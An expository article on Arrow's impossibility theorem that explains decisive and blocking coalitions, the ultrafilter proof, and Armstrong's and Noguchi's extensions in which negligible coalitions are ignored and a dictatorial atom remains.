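# Dictators and small controlling groups in preference aggregation with negligible coalitions

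## Rankings, groups and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies rules that turn the preferences of many people into one collective ranking. Its best-known result, which goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), is that the only rules satisfying a few conditions that look mild are those that follow a single person's preferences. The theorem assumes a finite population. Researchers later studied who controls the ranking when the population is so large, or the model so coarse, that some people and some groups are negligible.

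Three voters are enough to show the difficulty Arrow started from. Voter 1 ranks x over y over z, voter 2 ranks y over z over x, and voter 3 ranks z over x over y. If a majority decides each pair, voters 1 and 3 put x above y, voters 1 and 2 put y above z, and voters 2 and 3 put z above x. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, and whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other one. If the group votes on one pair and then compares the winner with the remaining alternative, the order of voting determines the outcome. Starting with x against y gives z, starting with y against z gives x, and starting with z against x gives y.

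The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Arrow thought it was more than a curiosity and cited then-recent proposals in the US Congress on federal aid to education, where the choices were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet and his successors studied the properties of particular voting methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow instead started with properties that one might want and asked which methods have them.

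The set of alternatives and the set of individuals are fixed. Each individual ranks all the alternatives, possibly with ties. The ranking is transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z. Only the order of the alternatives is used. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people.

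A profile is a list giving every individual's ranking. Three alternatives admit 13 rankings once ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a social ranking to each profile. Since the output must itself be a ranking, a cycle disqualifies a rule, and pairwise majority voting over three alternatives already fails at Condorcet's profile. Arrow's theorem, in its now standard form, concerns four conditions on such a rule:

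- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. If two profiles agree on that pair, person by person, the social rankings agree on it too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, meaning no individual whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever the others prefer.

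IIA is the least obvious of these. The Borda count, a points system that clubs often use, violates it. Suppose there are four candidates and a voter's first place earns 4 points, second place 3, third 2 and last 1. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates x, y, z, w; voter 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. Then x has 10 points and z has 8. Now let voters 1 and 2 move y to last place and change nothing else. All three voters compare x with z exactly as before, yet z rises to 10 points and ties with x. (Arrow used the same starting numbers but struck y off the ballot, which also produces a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that removing a candidate leaves everyone's preferences as they were, whereas IIA is about what happens when preferences change.)

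Scholars disagree about whether a good rule should satisfy IIA. The political scientist Iain McLean defends it, arguing that rules without it are grossly manipulable. Gerry Mackie replies that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. His example is the US presidential election of 2000, where IIA would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot and anyone could have asked voters about him. IIA is weaker than it may look in one respect, because on its own it allows a rule to treat different pairs of alternatives differently, so one group might prevail on x against y and another on z against w.

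Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function meets all four conditions when there are three or more alternatives and finitely many voters. An Arrovian rule is a social welfare function with unrestricted domain that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. Equivalently, then, every Arrovian rule in this setting has a dictator. Arrow first gave the argument for two individuals and three alternatives, and he derived the Pareto condition from two other conditions instead of assuming it.

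Arrow's result depends on the number of alternatives and the domain of allowed preferences. With only two alternatives, no cycle can arise and majority voting satisfies every condition on the list. Suppose instead that there are more alternatives but they lie along a line, like cold, warm and hot porridge, and each voter has a favourite point and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Arrow's result therefore applies only where preferences can vary widely enough for something like Condorcet's profile to occur.

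### What a dictator is not

Arrow's definition of a dictator covers only the dictator's strict preferences. If the dictator is indifferent between x and y, the definition does not constrain society's ranking of them, and Arrow supposed that some or all of the others would then decide. Under this definition, a rule that follows person 1's preferences, and person 2's wherever person 1 is indifferent, is still a dictatorship.

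The power to break ties does not make someone a dictator, because a dictator must win even when everyone else disagrees. In *Cooperative Games Lecture 8*, Airiau describes a committee of four that decides by majority, with member 1's choice prevailing if the vote is two against two. Member 1 wins with any single ally but loses when members 2, 3 and 4 vote together on the other side.

A person can meet Arrow's definition of a dictator without having any power, because the definition requires only that society's ranking agree with that person's strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no views of his own and sits on a committee of three that decides by majority vote. He adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest, so whenever he strictly prefers x to y, his neighbour does too, and their two votes form a majority. Zelig is therefore a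 dictator by the definition over the profiles that can actually arise, even though he is plainly a follower. Unrestricted domain removes this oddity, because the admissible profiles then include ones in which everyone else disagrees with the dictator and society still sides with the dictator.

### Decisive, blocking and pivotal groups

Most of the theory concerns groups, called coalitions. Any set of individuals is a coalition, even if its members have no agreement or organisation. In ordinary speech, "control" can mean any of three relations between a coalition and an outcome, and a result that holds for one often does not hold for another.

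A coalition is decisive if, for any alternatives x and y, society ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members strictly prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) distinguishes this from decisiveness for one particular pair, a seemingly weaker property. A dictator is a decisive coalition with one member, so non-dictatorship means that no single-member coalition is decisive (*Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, 2023).

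A blocking coalition can prevent society from ranking x above y, but it need not be able to impose the reverse. Every decisive coalition is blocking, since by imposing y above x it keeps x from coming out ahead. (Airiau uses the word more narrowly, for coalitions that can block and cannot win.)

A coalition is pivotal if it could change the result by changing its own reports while the others' reports stay fixed. Whether a coalition is pivotal depends on the profile as well as the rule, whereas whether it is decisive or blocking depends only on the rule.

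Airiau's committee can illustrate decisive, blocking and pivotal groups. Suppose member 1 has no casting vote, so that a two–two split leaves proposals x and y tied, and every member favours one proposal or the other. Any three members are decisive. Any two are blocking but not decisive. If both vote for y, x gets at most two votes and cannot win, but the other two members can force a tie by voting for x. A single member is neither decisive nor blocking, but can be pivotal. If members 1, 2 and 3 vote for x and member 4 votes for y, each of the first three is pivotal, because the vote would be tied if any one of them switched to y. If all four vote for x, no single member is pivotal, but any pair is.

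Restoring the casting vote changes who can do what:

| Coalition | A two–two split is a tie | Member 1 breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 alone | Neither decisive nor blocking | Neither decisive nor blocking |
| Members 1 and 2 | Blocking only | Decisive |
| Members 3 and 4 | Blocking only | Neither decisive nor blocking |
| Members 2, 3 and 4 | Decisive | Decisive |

Two coalitions of the same size can thus have quite different powers. In both versions, though, a decisive coalition stays decisive when members are added. Game theorists assume the same property in simple games, their model of yes-or-no committees. In *Topology of Simple Games* (2025), every coalition either wins or loses, and any coalition that contains a winning one also wins.

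Pivotality is the weakest of the three conditions. A decisive coalition is always pivotal, since it can overturn a ranking by reversing its own, but a voter who is pivotal in a close election may have no power in the next one. Showing that a handful of people could have changed the result therefore doesn't show that they can impose an outcome.

The difference between deciding and blocking also matters for attempts to escape Arrow's theorem. One such attempt requires society's strict preferences to be transitive but not its ties, so society may rank x level with y and y level with z while ranking x above z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule meeting this weaker condition and Arrow's other requirements is an oligarchy. Some group is decisive when its members agree, and each member alone can block any ranking that goes against his or her strict preference. An example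 is a four-member committee that ranks x above y only when all four agree. An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship, so the weaker condition avoids a dictator only when the oligarchy has several members, each with a veto.

### Measuring the size of a group

None of Arrow's conditions involves the number of people who hold a view. A measure lets us describe groups as small or negligible even when there are too many people to count. It assigns a non-negative number to each group in some collection. The empty group has measure zero, and the measure of non-overlapping groups combined is the sum of their measures. In the committee of four, each member could have measure 1/4. A null set is a group of measure zero, though it may have members.

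Robert Aumann's *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964) applied this idea to economics. Theories of perfect competition assume that no single trader can affect prices, but in a market with finitely many traders, each one has some influence, however slight. Aumann therefore let the traders be the points of the unit interval, all the numbers from 0 to 1, and measured a group by its length. The traders between 0 and 1/4 make up a quarter of the market, and any single trader has length zero. Totals across the market become integrals, which do not change when the value at a single point changes. Aumann thought this no stranger than treating a fluid as continuous when it consists of molecules. He also noted that the idealisation fails for a firm like General Motors, which is not anonymous. A market containing such a firm needs a mixed model, in which some traders are points in a continuum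 and others each have positive weight.

A measure is finitely additive if the sizes of any finite number of non-overlapping groups sum to the size of their union. It is countably additive if the same holds for an infinite sequence of groups, one for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Length is countably additive, so the infinitely many people located at fractions such as 1/2 or 3/7 form a null set, because one can list them in a sequence and each contributes zero. The whole interval can still have length 1 because no sequence can list all its points.

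Suppose a society has members numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the whole society has size 1. Countable additivity requires some member to have positive size, since otherwise the total would be a sum of zeros, but finite additivity allows every member to have size zero. For example, we can measure a group by the limit of its share of the first n members as n grows, which gives the even-numbered members size one half and each individual size zero. This limit does not exist for every group, but given the axiom of choice, there is a finitely additive measure that extends it to all groups. Under such a measure, a finite union of null sets is still null, while the union of an infinite sequence of null sets can be the whole society.

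Having a continuum of voters does not by itself prevent Condorcet's cycle. If each of his three rankings is held by a third of the unit interval, and the alternative preferred by the larger measure of voters wins each pair, the same cycle appears, with two thirds against one third each time. Unlike in a finite electorate, however, no individual is ever pivotal under this rule, because changing one person's ranking does not change any of the measures.

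That is true of majority voting, but adding a measure does not make it true of other rules. The rule that copies the ranking of the person at 0.3 accepts every profile and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, yet it has a dictator of measure zero. In Aumann's market one can ignore null coalitions because his definitions of trade and equilibrium use integrals. Arrow's conditions do not require a social welfare function to ignore null sets, so anyone who wants this has to impose it as a further condition.

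## Decisive coalitions and the proof that one voter decides

Arrow's conditions limit which groups can be decisive, even though none of them refers to groups. Under any Arrovian rule for three or more alternatives, the members common to any two decisive coalitions also form a decisive coalition, and whenever a decisive coalition is split in two, one of the parts is decisive. In a finite society, repeated splitting ends with one person, the dictator. According to the economist Cato, most proofs of Arrow's theorem take this route. They first show that a group with power over some pair of alternatives has power over all pairs, and then that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

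Each step uses a profile constructed for that step, and the rule is defined on it because the domain is unrestricted. A list such as x, y, z ranks alternatives from best to worst.

### From one pair to every pair

Suppose that in a single profile, every member of a group G strictly prefers x to y, everyone else strictly prefers y to x, and society ranks x above y. By IIA, society ranks x above y in every other profile with the same division of opinion on that pair. This can fail under the Borda count, which violates IIA. In the earlier example, voters 1 and 2 got x above z against voter 3's opposition, but x and z tied once those two voters moved y. Amartya Sen called a group "almost decisive" for x over y if it always gets x above y when everyone else opposes it. A fully decisive group also gets x above y when some outsiders agree with it or are indifferent.

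To handle outsiders who agree with G or are indifferent, Arrow added the condition that raising an alternative in someone's ranking never harms it. Later proofs replace this condition with a third alternative, z. Suppose every member of G ranks x above y and y above z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z and ranks x against z however they like. Society ranks x above y, because G prevails on that pair when everyone else opposes it. Everyone prefers y to z, so society ranks y above z by weak Pareto. By transitivity, it ranks x above z. Since the outsiders could have ranked x against z in any way, IIA implies that society ranks x above z whenever all of G does, which makes G decisive for x over z in the full sense.

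Repeating the argument with other rankings takes G through all six ordered pairs:

| G already wins on | Members of G rank | Everyone agrees on | G is decisive for |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y, if all others oppose | x, y, z | y over z | x over z |
| x over z | y, x, z | y over x | y over z |
| y over z | y, z, x | z over x | y over x |
| y over x | z, y, x | z over y | z over x |
| z over x | z, x, y | x over y | z over y |
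| z over y | x, z, y | x over z | x over y |

The last row covers the pair we started with, but G's preference on it now prevails whatever the others prefer. G's rankings in the first five rows are those of Arrow's 1950 proof, in which G was one person and "everyone else" was one other person.

If there are more than three alternatives, replacing one alternative at a time extends G's decisiveness to any pair. *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) uses a single profile when the two pairs share no alternative. Suppose G is decisive for x over y, its members rank four alternatives in the order z, x, y, w, and everyone ranks z above x and y above w. Society must then rank z above x, x above y and y above w, so it ranks z above w, however voters outside G rank z against w.

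Economists call this result the spread of decisiveness, the contagion lemma or the field expansion lemma. It rules out separate groups deciding separate pairs, which IIA alone would allow. Under an Arrovian rule, each group would be decisive on every pair, so the rule could not produce a consistent ranking when the groups disagreed.

### Two decisive coalitions have a decisive overlap

Let A and B be decisive coalitions. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* divides society into four parts and gives them these rankings:

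| Individuals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both A and B | z, x, y |
| In A only | x, y, z |
| In B only | y, z, x |
| In neither | y, x, z |

Everyone in B prefers z to x, so society ranks z above x. Everyone in A prefers x to y, so society ranks x above y. By transitivity, society ranks z above y. But only the people in both A and B prefer z to y, and everyone else prefers y to z. Since society sides with the overlap on this pair against everyone else, the overlap is decisive on every pair.

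If the overlap were empty, everyone would prefer y to z in this profile while society ranked z above y, which would violate weak Pareto. Any two decisive coalitions therefore have at least one member in common.

The first three rankings in the table produce Condorcet's cycle, and the result explains why majority voting among three people cannot be an Arrovian rule. Suppose any two of the three voters were decisive together. Voters 1 and 2 would be decisive, and so would voters 1 and 3, so voter 1 would be decisive alone. But voters 2 and 3 would also be decisive, which is a contradiction because two coalitions with no member in common cannot both be decisive.

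### One part of a decisive coalition is decisive

Now let D be a decisive coalition and divide its members into two non-empty parts, P and Q, in any way at all. The same three rankings are enough:

| Individuals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In P | y, z, x |
| In Q | x, y, z |
| Outside D | z, x, y |

Everyone in D prefers y to z, so society ranks y above z. What remains is where society places x:

- If society ranks x above z, then Q has prevailed. Only its members prefer x to z, and everyone else prefers z to x. Q is therefore decisive.
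- If society does not rank x above z, then z is at least level with x. Since y is above z, society must rank y above x. Only the members of P prefer y to x, and everyone else prefers x to y, so P is decisive.

P and Q cannot both be decisive, because they have no member in common. The same reasoning applies when D is the whole society and nobody is outside it. So for any coalition, either the coalition or its complement is decisive.

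This step requires more of the social ranking than the earlier steps did. In the second case, z may be tied with x, and y must still rank above x. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the spread of decisiveness requires only society's strict preferences to be transitive, whereas the shrinking of decisive groups requires ties to be transitive as well. If ties were not transitive, society could rank y above z and place x level with both, and neither P nor Q would be decisive. This is why Gibbard's oligarchies, in which several people each hold a veto, are possible when only strict preferences must be transitive.

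Arrow reached the corresponding point for two people by showing that, if neither is a dictator, society must be indifferent between any two alternatives on which they strictly disagree. Such a society is impossible. Suppose one person ranks the alternatives x, y, z and the other ranks them z, x, y. They disagree about x against z and about y against z, so society must be indifferent between x and z and between y and z. It must then be indifferent between x and y, although both people prefer x.

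### The decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter

Under an Arrovian rule for at least three alternatives, the family of decisive coalitions has these properties:

- The whole society belongs to it, by weak Pareto.
- The empty coalition does not. If it did, society would have to rank x above y and y above x in every profile.
- Any coalition that contains a decisive coalition is decisive. This follows from the definition, since a larger group agrees on x over y only when the smaller one does.
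- The overlap of two decisive coalitions is decisive.
- For every coalition, either it or its complement is decisive.

Mathematicians call a family with the first four properties a filter, and a filter that also has the last property an ultrafilter. The simplest ultrafilter consists of all the coalitions that contain one particular person, who is said to generate it. If these coalitions are the decisive ones, that person is a dictator.

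Arrow introduced decisive coalitions. Two decades later, Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, proved that the decisive coalitions of an Arrovian rule form an ultrafilter, and that a single person generates it exactly when the rule is dictatorial. Hansson (1976), in *The existence of group preference functions*, also proved that the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. His paper had circulated as a working paper since 1972, and an earlier version dates from 1971.

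Hansson also proved the converse, as Noguchi explains in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2010). For any ultrafilter of coalitions, some Arrovian rule has exactly those coalitions as its decisive ones. Arrow's conditions therefore place no restriction on the family of decisive coalitions beyond its being an ultrafilter. Two Arrovian rules with the same decisive coalitions can still differ, for instance in how they rank two alternatives when a dictator is indifferent between them.

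### Halving a society of eight

Suppose eight voters, numbered 1 to 8, use an Arrovian rule to rank three alternatives. By weak Pareto, all eight together are decisive. If we split them into voters 1–4 and voters 5–8, one of the halves is decisive. Suppose it is voters 5–8. If we split those four into the pairs 5–6 and 7–8, one of the pairs is decisive. Suppose it is voters 5 and 6. Then one of those two voters is decisive alone and is therefore a dictator.

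Three halvings were enough because 8 = 2³. A society of 1,024 needs ten, since 1,024 = 2¹⁰, and 28 are enough for an electorate of 200 million. Halving is the quickest choice, but removing one person at a time would also work, because the argument holds for any division.

The argument has used all of Arrow's four conditions except non-dictatorship, which fails because voter 6 is a dictator. This completes the proof for eight voters, and the same reasoning works for any finite number. The lecture slides *Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* credit the version with successive divisions to Sen.

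The order of the divisions cannot affect which voter is left at the end. If we had first divided the odd-numbered voters from the even-numbered ones, the even-numbered half would have been decisive because it contains voter 6. In every later division, the side containing voter 6 would also have been decisive. No other voter could be decisive alone, because any two decisive coalitions must share a member, and two different single-voter coalitions share none.

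Anyone able to apply the rule to chosen profiles could find the dictator by repeated halving. Each test uses a profile in which all members of one group prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. If the group is decisive, society ranks x above y; otherwise the group's complement is decisive, and society ranks y above x. Ten such tests would identify the dictator among 1,024 voters.

The proof can also skip the halving and start from a decisive coalition with the fewest members, which exists because the society is finite. If this coalition had two or more members, one part of it would be a smaller decisive coalition, so it has exactly one. Cato's own proof also uses a minimal group, but doesn't prove the spread of decisiveness as a separate step. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* shows that the reasoning in both versions needs nothing beyond primitive recursive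 arithmetic, a weak formal system that some logicians identify with finite reasoning.

### Why two alternatives are not enough

Every profile in the proof ranks three alternatives. If there are only two, x and y, transitivity cannot link one social preference to another through a third alternative, and the coalitions that are decisive for x against y need not satisfy the overlap result.

In Airiau's committee of four, for example, member 1 breaks ties. When the committee votes on two proposals, exactly one side is decisive however the members split. Members 1 and 2 are decisive together, and so are members 1 and 3. Only member 1 belongs to both pairs, and member 1 alone is not decisive because the other three can outvote him. The committee has no dictator and violates none of Arrow's conditions.

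If the committee applies the same procedure to each pair from three alternatives, the profile from the overlap argument produces a cycle. Suppose member 1 ranks them z, x, y; member 2, x, y, z; member 3, y, z, x; and member 4, y, x, z. The committee splits evenly between z and x, and member 1 uses the casting vote to choose z. It also splits evenly between x and y, and member 1 chooses x. But members 2, 3 and 4 all prefer y to z, so y beats z by three votes to one.

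Three alternatives are not enough either if the domain excludes profiles that the proof needs. In the table for splitting D, z is last in one ranking, x in another and y in the third. That profile cannot arise under Black's restriction, in which the alternatives lie along a line and nobody ranks the middle one last. But Arrow's conclusion does not need every logically possible profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical proof of this kind requires only that preferences over some three alternatives are unrestricted.

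### The proof never counts people

The profiles above sort individuals by the coalitions they belong to, regardless of how many people are in each coalition. For any division of society into two sides, exactly one side is decisive, however unequal the sides are. Eight voters form 256 coalitions, counting the empty one, and exactly half are decisive. If voter 6 is the dictator, the decisive coalitions are the 128 that contain voter 6, so voter 6 alone is decisive and the other seven together are not.

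A rule cannot avoid this by always letting the larger side decide, because no threshold from a bare majority to unanimity is compatible with Arrow's conditions. Suppose any seven of the eight voters were decisive. There are eight coalitions of seven, each missing a different voter, so no voter belongs to all of them. But the overlap of two decisive coalitions must also be decisive, so taking the overlaps one after another would eventually make the empty coalition decisive, which is impossible. Any threshold below seven fails in the same way. If instead only all eight together were decisive, neither half of the society would be, although one of them must be.

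The ultrafilter result still holds when the members of society are the points of the unit interval and coalitions are measured instead of counted, as long as the rule accepts the profiles that the proof uses. If a coalition of measure 0.001 disagrees with its complement of measure 0.999, Arrow's conditions do not require the rule to follow the larger one. Only the halving argument depends on the society being finite, since in an infinite society repeated halving may never isolate one person.

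## Negligible coalitions and the dictator who remains

Arrow's conditions allow a rule to copy the preferences of one person who has measure zero. To exclude such rules, we have to specify which groups are too small to matter and require the rule to ignore them. *Arrow's theorem with restricted coalition algebras* (Armstrong, 1980) introduced a model that makes this possible. But even when the rule ignores small groups, one group still dictates if society consists of finitely many groups that cannot be split further.

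### Individuals, coalitions and an ideal

Armstrong's model has three parts:

- A set of individuals, finite or infinite.
- A coalition algebra, which is the collection of groups that the model recognises. It is closed under union, intersection and complement, so a model that recognises women and pensioners also recognises female pensioners and everyone who is not one.
- A family of negligible coalitions. Every recognised part of a negligible coalition is negligible, and so is the union of two negligible coalitions. Mathematicians call such a family an ideal.

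It follows that any finite union of negligible coalitions is negligible, but an infinite union need not be.

Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow’s Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, interprets the recognised coalitions as those that a planner can observe. The choice of algebra therefore limits the profiles, because for any alternatives x and y, the people who rank x at least as high as y must form a recognised coalition. The people who strictly prefer x, those who strictly prefer y and those who are indifferent then form recognised coalitions too. Unrestricted domain now means that the rule accepts every profile of this kind. The proofs in the previous section still work, because each proof assigns one ranking to each of a few recognised coalitions.

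Arrow's setting is the special case in which society is finite, every group is a recognised coalition, and only the empty coalition is negligible. In Kirman and Sondermann's setting, the recognised coalitions are those that have a measure, and the negligible ones are the null sets. We can also define an ideal without a measure by listing the groups we want to treat as negligible, as long as the list is closed in the two ways just described.

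### What it means to ignore a group

Noguchi builds the requirement to ignore negligible coalitions into two of Arrow's conditions:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone outside some negligible coalition strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- IIA: if two profiles agree on x against y, person by person, outside some negligible coalition, society ranks x against y in the same way in both.

Suppose the members of a negligible coalition N change their rankings in any way, while everyone else's rankings stay the same. The old and new profiles agree outside N on every pair of alternatives, so by IIA the social ranking of every pair is unchanged. N is therefore never pivotal.

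If null sets are negligible, these conditions exclude the rule that copies the preferences of the person at 0.3 in the unit interval. When that person prefers y to x and everyone else prefers x to y, weak Pareto requires x to be ranked above y, but the rule ranks y above x.

The new version of IIA, combined with Arrow's original weak Pareto condition, implies the new Pareto condition. Suppose everyone outside N prefers x to y. If the members of N switch to preferring x as well, everyone agrees, so by weak Pareto society ranks x above y. Under the new IIA, the switch cannot have affected this ranking, so society must have ranked x above y before it.

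The new weak Pareto condition does not by itself prevent a negligible person from breaking ties. A rule could follow voter 1, who is not negligible, and follow some negligible person wherever voter 1 is indifferent. If everyone outside a negligible coalition prefers x to y, then voter 1 does too, so the rule satisfies the new weak Pareto condition. It also satisfies Arrow's original IIA, and only the new IIA excludes it. In a society with negligible coalitions, "Arrovian rule" will mean a rule that satisfies both weak Pareto and IIA in Noguchi's form.

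### No negligible coalition is decisive

Suppose a negligible coalition N were decisive. Consider a profile in which all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Society must rank x above y because N is decisive. By weak Pareto, it must also rank y above x, because N is negligible and everyone outside it prefers y. This is a contradiction, so N is not decisive.

Noguchi's proof does not use weak Pareto. He defines a coalition as decisive if it prevails whenever all its members outside some negligible group agree. A negligible coalition meets this condition whatever its members prefer, so if it were decisive, society would have to rank x above y and y above x in every profile.

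Armstrong called a rule N-competitive, where N is the ideal of negligible coalitions, if no coalition in N is decisive. A rule that satisfies Arrow's original conditions is N-competitive exactly when it satisfies the new weak Pareto condition. Either a negligible coalition or its complement is decisive, so if the negligible coalition is not, everyone else together is. An N-competitive rule can still let a negligible person break ties.

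Weak Pareto also prevents the whole society from being negligible. If it were, nobody would be outside the negligible coalition to disagree, so the condition would apply to every profile, and society would again have to rank x above y and y above x.

A coalition can fail to be decisive without being negligible. In the society of eight where voter 6 dictates, the outcome may depend on the other seven voters' preferences when voter 6 is indifferent, which would be impossible if those seven were negligible.

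### Merging coalitions that differ negligibly

A decisive coalition D stays decisive if we remove a negligible group N from it. By weak Pareto, the people outside N form a decisive coalition. The remaining members of D are the intersection of that coalition with D, and the intersection of two decisive coalitions is decisive. A decisive coalition also stays decisive when people are added to it. Adding or removing a negligible group therefore never changes whether a coalition is decisive.

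We can therefore treat two coalitions as equal if the people who belong to exactly one of them form a negligible coalition. Suppose society is the unit interval and null sets are negligible. The coalition of everyone between 0 and 1/2 then counts as the same coalition if we remove the person at 0.3 or add all the people located at rational numbers.

Unions, intersections and complements are still well defined after this merging. If we replace A and B by coalitions that differ from them negligibly, their union changes only negligibly, because the union of two negligible coalitions is negligible. The same is true of their intersection and complements. Mathematicians call the merged collection the quotient algebra. Every negligible coalition merges with the empty one, so the empty coalition is the only negligible one in the quotient.

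This construction lets Noguchi reuse the older proofs. He determines the structure of the decisive coalitions for societies in which only the empty coalition is negligible, then applies the same reasoning to the quotient algebra, citing Armstrong. The decisive coalitions of an Arrovian rule still form an ultrafilter, which contains no negligible coalition. A negligible individual is identified with the empty coalition in the quotient algebra and so cannot be a dictator.

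### One atom dictates

An atom is a non-negligible coalition that cannot be split into two non-negligible ones. In Arrow's setting, the atoms are the single individuals. In other settings an atom can have many members, but it behaves like one voter, because almost all its members agree in the following sense. Any profile divides them into three recognised coalitions, according to whether they prefer x to y, prefer y to x or are indifferent. Two of these coalitions must be negligible, since otherwise the atom could be split into two non-negligible ones. All but a negligible part of the atom therefore ranks x and y the same way. If there are finitely many alternatives, all but a negligible part shares the same complete ranking, because there are only finitely many pairs and the dissenters on all of them combined are still negligible.

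Noguchi calls a decisive coalition dictatorial if every decisive coalition inside it differs from it by only a negligible group. He proves that if there are three or more alternatives and society is a union of finitely many non-overlapping atoms, every Arrovian rule has a dictatorial coalition. This coalition is one of the atoms and is unique up to a negligible group.

We find the dictatorial atom by splitting society repeatedly, as in the proof for eight voters, but removing one atom at a time. With n atoms, we reach a decisive atom D after at most n − 1 splits. No other atom in the list can be decisive, because two decisive coalitions always share a member.

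We must still show that D is dictatorial. No negligible coalition is decisive, so any decisive coalition E inside D is non-negligible. Since D is an atom, E must contain all of D except a negligible set of members.

Suppose F is also dictatorial. The overlap of D and F is decisive and lies inside both. D and F each differ from this overlap only negligibly, by the definition of a dictatorial coalition, so they differ only negligibly from each other.

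When every individual is an atom and only the empty coalition is negligible, the result reduces to Arrow's theorem. Noguchi's version is somewhat more general because it requires society's strict preferences to be transitive, but not its ties. It also requires society to strictly prefer one of two alternatives whenever all but a negligible group of people have a strict preference between them. Gibbard's oligarchies with several members violate this second requirement because two members who strictly disagree can each veto the other's choice.

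Noguchi also shows that a dictatorial coalition must be an atom. If it could be split into two non-negligible parts, one part would be decisive while leaving out a non-negligible part of the coalition. An atomless society therefore has no dictatorial coalition.

#### Ties in the dictatorial atom

Armstrong (1985), in *Precisely dictatorial social welfare functions*, corrected an error in his earlier theorem about ultrafilters. As Mihara states the corrected version, society ranks x above y if the people who strictly prefer x to y form a decisive coalition, but the converse need not hold. For example, the dictatorial atom may be indifferent between x and y, and a second atom may break the tie. Mihara describes rules with a hierarchy of such tie-breakers, and a rule can settle any remaining ties by a fixed ranking independent of anyone's preferences.

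Armstrong called a rule "precisely dictatorial" if society ranks x above y only when a decisive coalition strictly prefers x. He showed that these are the rules that satisfy relational monotonicity, which means that if society ranks x above y, it continues to do so as long as everyone who strictly prefers x to y still does. A rule with a tie-breaker lacks this property. Suppose voter 1 is the dictator but is indifferent between x and y, and voter 2 breaks the tie in favour of x. If voter 1 then comes to prefer y, society switches to y, even though everyone who preferred x still does.

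### Four societies

The theorem depends on the number of atoms, and therefore on all three parts of Armstrong's model. The table describes four societies in these terms.

| Society | Individuals | Recognised coalitions | Negligible coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters and a crowd | Voters 1, 2 and 3, and a separate person for each point of the unit interval | All groups | All groups drawn from the crowd |
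| Five blocs | Any population divided into five blocs | Blocs and unions of blocs | Only the empty one |
| An endless list | 1, 2, 3 and so on | All groups | All finite groups |
| A maximal ideal | Any population | Any coalition algebra | Exactly one of each coalition and its complement |

#### Three voters and a crowd

Each of the three voters is an atom, and remains one if we add the crowd to him, because the crowd as a whole is negligible. Society is therefore a union of three atoms, and one of the voters is a dictator. If the dictator is voter 2 and he prefers x to y, society ranks x above y even if voters 1 and 3 and the entire crowd prefer y.

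Merging leaves eight coalitions, one for each subset of the three voters. The result depends only on those voters' rankings, as in a committee of three. The crowd cannot break ties when voter 2 is indifferent, though voters 1 and 3 may be able to.

The conclusion would not follow if each member of the crowd were negligible but the crowd as a whole were not. Suppose each of the three voters has measure 1/4, the crowd has the remaining 1/4 spread evenly along the interval, and only null sets are negligible. This resembles Aumann's mixed markets. The crowd now contains no atom, because we can split any part with positive measure into two parts that also have positive measure. Either one of the three voters dictates, or the crowd is decisive against all three together and no coalition is dictatorial.

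#### Five blocs

Suppose an authority records a single ranking for each of five regions. The recognised coalitions are the 32 groups made up of whole regions, including the empty group. The admissible profiles are those in which everyone within a region has the same ranking. Each region is an atom, and one of them dictates. The 16 coalitions that contain it are decisive and the other 16 are not. Population makes no difference, so a region with 2% of the people could dictate to the other four.

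Every resident of that region meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, much as Zelig did, because whenever one resident strictly prefers x to y, the whole region does. Mihara gives an extreme case in which the only recognised coalitions are the empty one and the whole society. Every individual is then a dictator under any rule that satisfies weak Pareto. He suggests avoiding this by requiring the coalition algebra to contain every single-member coalition. Noguchi calls an individual a dictator only if that individual alone forms a recognised coalition.

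We cannot infer from the theorem who has power inside the region. Its residents might arrive at their ranking by a fair procedure, or one resident might impose it on the others. If we want an Arrovian rule that also accepts profiles in which residents of the same region disagree, we have to recognise individuals as coalitions. In a finite population, one resident of the dictating region is then a dictator.

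#### An endless list

Suppose a society's individuals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and finite groups are negligible. Every non-negligible coalition is then infinite, and we can split it into two infinite coalitions by assigning its members alternately to each. There are therefore no atoms, and no coalition is dictatorial. No individual can be a dictator either, since every individual is negligible.

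The decisive coalitions still form an ultrafilter. By weak Pareto, it contains every coalition whose complement is finite. It must also contain either the coalition of even-numbered individuals or the coalition of odd-numbered ones, but the choice of negligible coalitions does not determine which.

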